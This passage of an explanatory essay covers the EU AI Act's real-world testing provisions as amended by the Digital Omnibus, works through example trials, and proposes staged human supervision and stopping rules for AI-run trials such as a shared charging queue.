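The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, widened real-world testing. Article 60 used to cover only the uses in Annex III, but now also covers high-risk AI in one group of regulated products, which includes toys and medical devices. A new Article 60a lets member states allow tests of AI in a second group, which includes cars, aircraft and, since July, machinery. They must first adopt a framework for such tests and notify the Commission.

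These frameworks must include most of the safeguards in Article 60, but not all of them:

| Safeguard in Article 60 | Under Article 60a |
|---|---|
| The authority approves the plan, sometimes by staying silent | The company and the authority must agree on a plan |
| Registration in the EU database | Not on the list |
| A company or legal representative based in the EU, and limits on sending data abroad | Carried over |
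| Six-month limit with one extension | Carried over |
| Protection of vulnerable people, and an agreement with the organization using the system | Carried over |
| Informed consent, with the law enforcement exception | Carried over |
| Oversight by qualified people | Carried over |
| Decisions that people can reverse and disregard | Not on the list |
| Withdrawal, inspections, incident reports and liability | Carried over |

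The new approval step is arguably stricter, since a company needs the authority's agreement and cannot proceed if the authority doesn't answer. The missing requirement for reversible decisions may be deliberate, because nobody can reverse a car's decision to brake. But the consent rules still apply, so participants must be told how to ask for a decision to be reversed, even though the framework need not make reversal possible. They must also receive the test's EU identification number, which comes from a registration step that Article 60a leaves out. A member state can fill both gaps in its own framework, which must in any case ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

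Articles 60 and 61 have applied since August 2, 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* gives the same date for the new testing provisions, though no test can start under Article 60a until a member state has adopted a framework. The main duties for high-risk systems apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

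The article that classifies systems as high-risk has also been postponed, so a company could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet and that Article 60 does not yet apply to anything. The more natural reading is that the EU wanted companies to be able to test their systems before the main duties begin.

The delay also means that, until December 2027, the software company needs each worker's consent to test its program on 40 people, but the Act does not require consent if the company skips the test and sells the finished program to every warehouse in Europe. Employment and data protection law still apply. After that date, employers will have to tell workers before using a high-risk system, but the Act will still not require their consent. This part of the law fits Meyer's complaint that people scrutinize tests more than untested policies.

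European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, and several partner organizations opposed the changes. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) argues that the delay encourages companies to sell systems before the deadline, because systems already on the market may escape the high-risk duties unless their design changes substantially. EDRi also objects to the special treatment of machinery, since AI in machines can affect how fast people work and which tasks they get. On real-world testing, EDRi says only that the Omnibus weakens or complicates the safeguards. The omission of reversibility supports that criticism, but the need to agree on a plan counts against it.

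### Four trials under the law

A paid redistribution game like the voting game would not come under Article 60. Annex III does not list sharing out coins among volunteers, and the Act does not apply to AI that researchers develop and use solely for scientific research. The game is closer to a simulated environment than to real-world conditions. In the United States, the Common Rule would apply if a federal agency paid for the game, and Maryland's law could apply even if a company paid. If a government later used the same AI to decide who receives welfare benefits, Annex III would cover that use, and testing it on real claimants would require their consent.

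The warehouse program is the clearest case for Article 60. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* explains that the employment category includes allocating tasks based on people's behavior or traits, and that it protects freelancers and platform workers as well as employees. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* reports that the Commission's guidelines, which are still a draft and not binding, treat shift-scheduling algorithms as presumptively high-risk. A company might argue that its program falls outside the category if it ignored individual behavior and filled shifts strictly in the order of requests, but could hardly do so if the program rewarded punctual workers with better shifts.

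Consent would be awkward to organize. At the 95% acceptance rate used earlier, the chance that all 40 workers would agree is about 13%, so the warehouse would probably need two rotas. If 30 agreed, the program could allocate three quarters of the shifts and a manager could allocate the rest. Each rota would need its fair share of nights and Sundays, because workers must not suffer for refusing. A union representative could collect the consent forms to reduce pressure from managers, although managers would still see from the rota who had refused.

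A ranking rule on a social platform would usually fall outside Article 60, however many people it affected, because Annex III covers AI intended to influence elections or referendums but not the ranking of posts in general. Coverage depends on the company's intention, so a rule designed to persuade people to vote for a party would be covered, but one meant to keep people scrolling would not, even if it changed votes. Article 60 also applies only before a system goes into use, so it does not cover platforms' routine A/B tests of systems they already operate.

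Since the July changes, the AI Office, part of the Commission, has had sole responsibility for enforcing the AI Act against AI systems built into very large online platforms. The Digital Services Act separately requires these platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Neither law requires a platform to ask users before it tests an ordinary ranking rule. The AI Act does ban AI systems that use deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm, even if users have signed a consent form.

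The housing association's charging queue would probably fall outside Article 60 too, because allocating car chargers is not a listed use. The residents would then depend on the association's own rules, or on a university committee if academics ran the trial.

### Loosening supervision in stages

Approving a trial still leaves open how closely to supervise it. One option is to start with close supervision and loosen it in stages. For example, if a clinic lets an AI issue acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, a physician might approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after prescriptions are issued for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

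The numbers make sense for errors that affect patients independently. If the AI made a certain mistake with one patient in 100, the mistake would have a 63% chance of occurring at least once among the first 100 patients and a 99% chance among the first 500. The physician would also have to recognize it.

Counting people does not work for a group rule, because 300 households that share one set of chargers amount to a single case. If one of them behaves badly, all the others feel it. Supervision should therefore loosen with the number of separate groups and the time they have spent under the rule. A trial in twenty buildings, each with its own chargers, might go through similar stages:

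| AI prescriptions | A charging queue |
|---|---|
| A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients | A manager approves every night's queue in one building for four weeks |
| A physician reviews prescriptions afterwards, up to the 500th patient | The program runs the queue in five buildings for eight weeks, and the manager reviews every household's waits each week |
| A physician checks a weekly sample | The other buildings join, and the manager checks a sample of nights and each household's total wait every month |

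Before the first stage, the program could calculate a queue every night while the old system still decided who charged. This would put nobody at risk and would expose obvious faults, such as a missing slot for a disabled driver. It would not show how residents would respond to the new queue, because they would have no reason to change their habits.

The manager has a harder job than the physician. A physician can often spot a wrong prescription from one patient's record, but a queue can look reasonable every night and still put the same household last all month. The manager therefore needs running totals for each household as well as the nightly queue. Approving 28 similar queues in a row could also become a formality. The association could occasionally insert a faulty queue to check whether the manager notices, provided the manager has agreed in advance and the faulty queue never takes effect.

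Residents also learn how the rule works during the trial. In the first month they may unplug promptly because the queue is new, but by the third some may have found that moving the car for five minutes resets their score. A first month without problems is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the trial. If the designers change the formula, supervision should return to the first stage in at least one building. A program that adjusts its own formula should do so only between stages, so that the manager supervises the same rule throughout each stage.

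### Stopping rules

A stopping rule sets out in advance what would end or pause a trial. It matters because people who have spent a year working on a new queue can easily find reasons to keep the trial going. Some events should stop it at once, such as disabled drivers losing their reserved slots. Long waits are harder to judge because a few will happen by chance in any queue.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that under any ordinary queue each of 300 households has a 1% chance per night of waiting more than an hour, independently of other nights and households. If the association pauses the trial whenever a household has three such waits within a fortnight, an ordinary queue would have about a 45% chance of being paused over six fortnights. Requiring four long waits would reduce that chance to below 2%. It would still protect a night worker who had a 50% chance of a long wait each night under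 the formula, because that household would reach four long waits in a given fortnight 97% of the time. The association could use both thresholds, with three waits prompting the manager to look into the household's case and four pausing the trial.

Several people should be able to invoke these rules. The manager on duty must be able to return to the old queue the same night without asking the designers. An outside reviewer, such as a member of the ethics committee, should see the totals regularly and be able to end the trial. The designers can stop it too, but they should not decide whether it resumes after a pause, because they have the most to gain from a good result.

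Residents need to be able to pause the trial by petition. A majority vote would not help the 20 households of night workers in the earlier example, so a petition should require fewer than 20 signatures, perhaps ten. Each petition could pause the trial for a week while the outside reviewer examined the figures, and the same complaint could count only once, so that ten residents who habitually overuse the chargers could not block the trial indefinitely.

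According to ai-act-law.eu, the authority may also suspend or end a test under Article 60, or require changes to it, after learning of a serious incident or finding other grounds to think that the conditions are not met. The information can come from anyone, so a warehouse worker or a union could report a missing consent form directly to the authority. Workers can only withdraw one by one, although a test would soon stop being useful if most of them did.

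The association should keep the old booking system running until the trial ends, so that whoever stops the trial can switch residents back to it. It should also tell residents beforehand what will happen to the slots they have already booked if the new queue ends suddenly.
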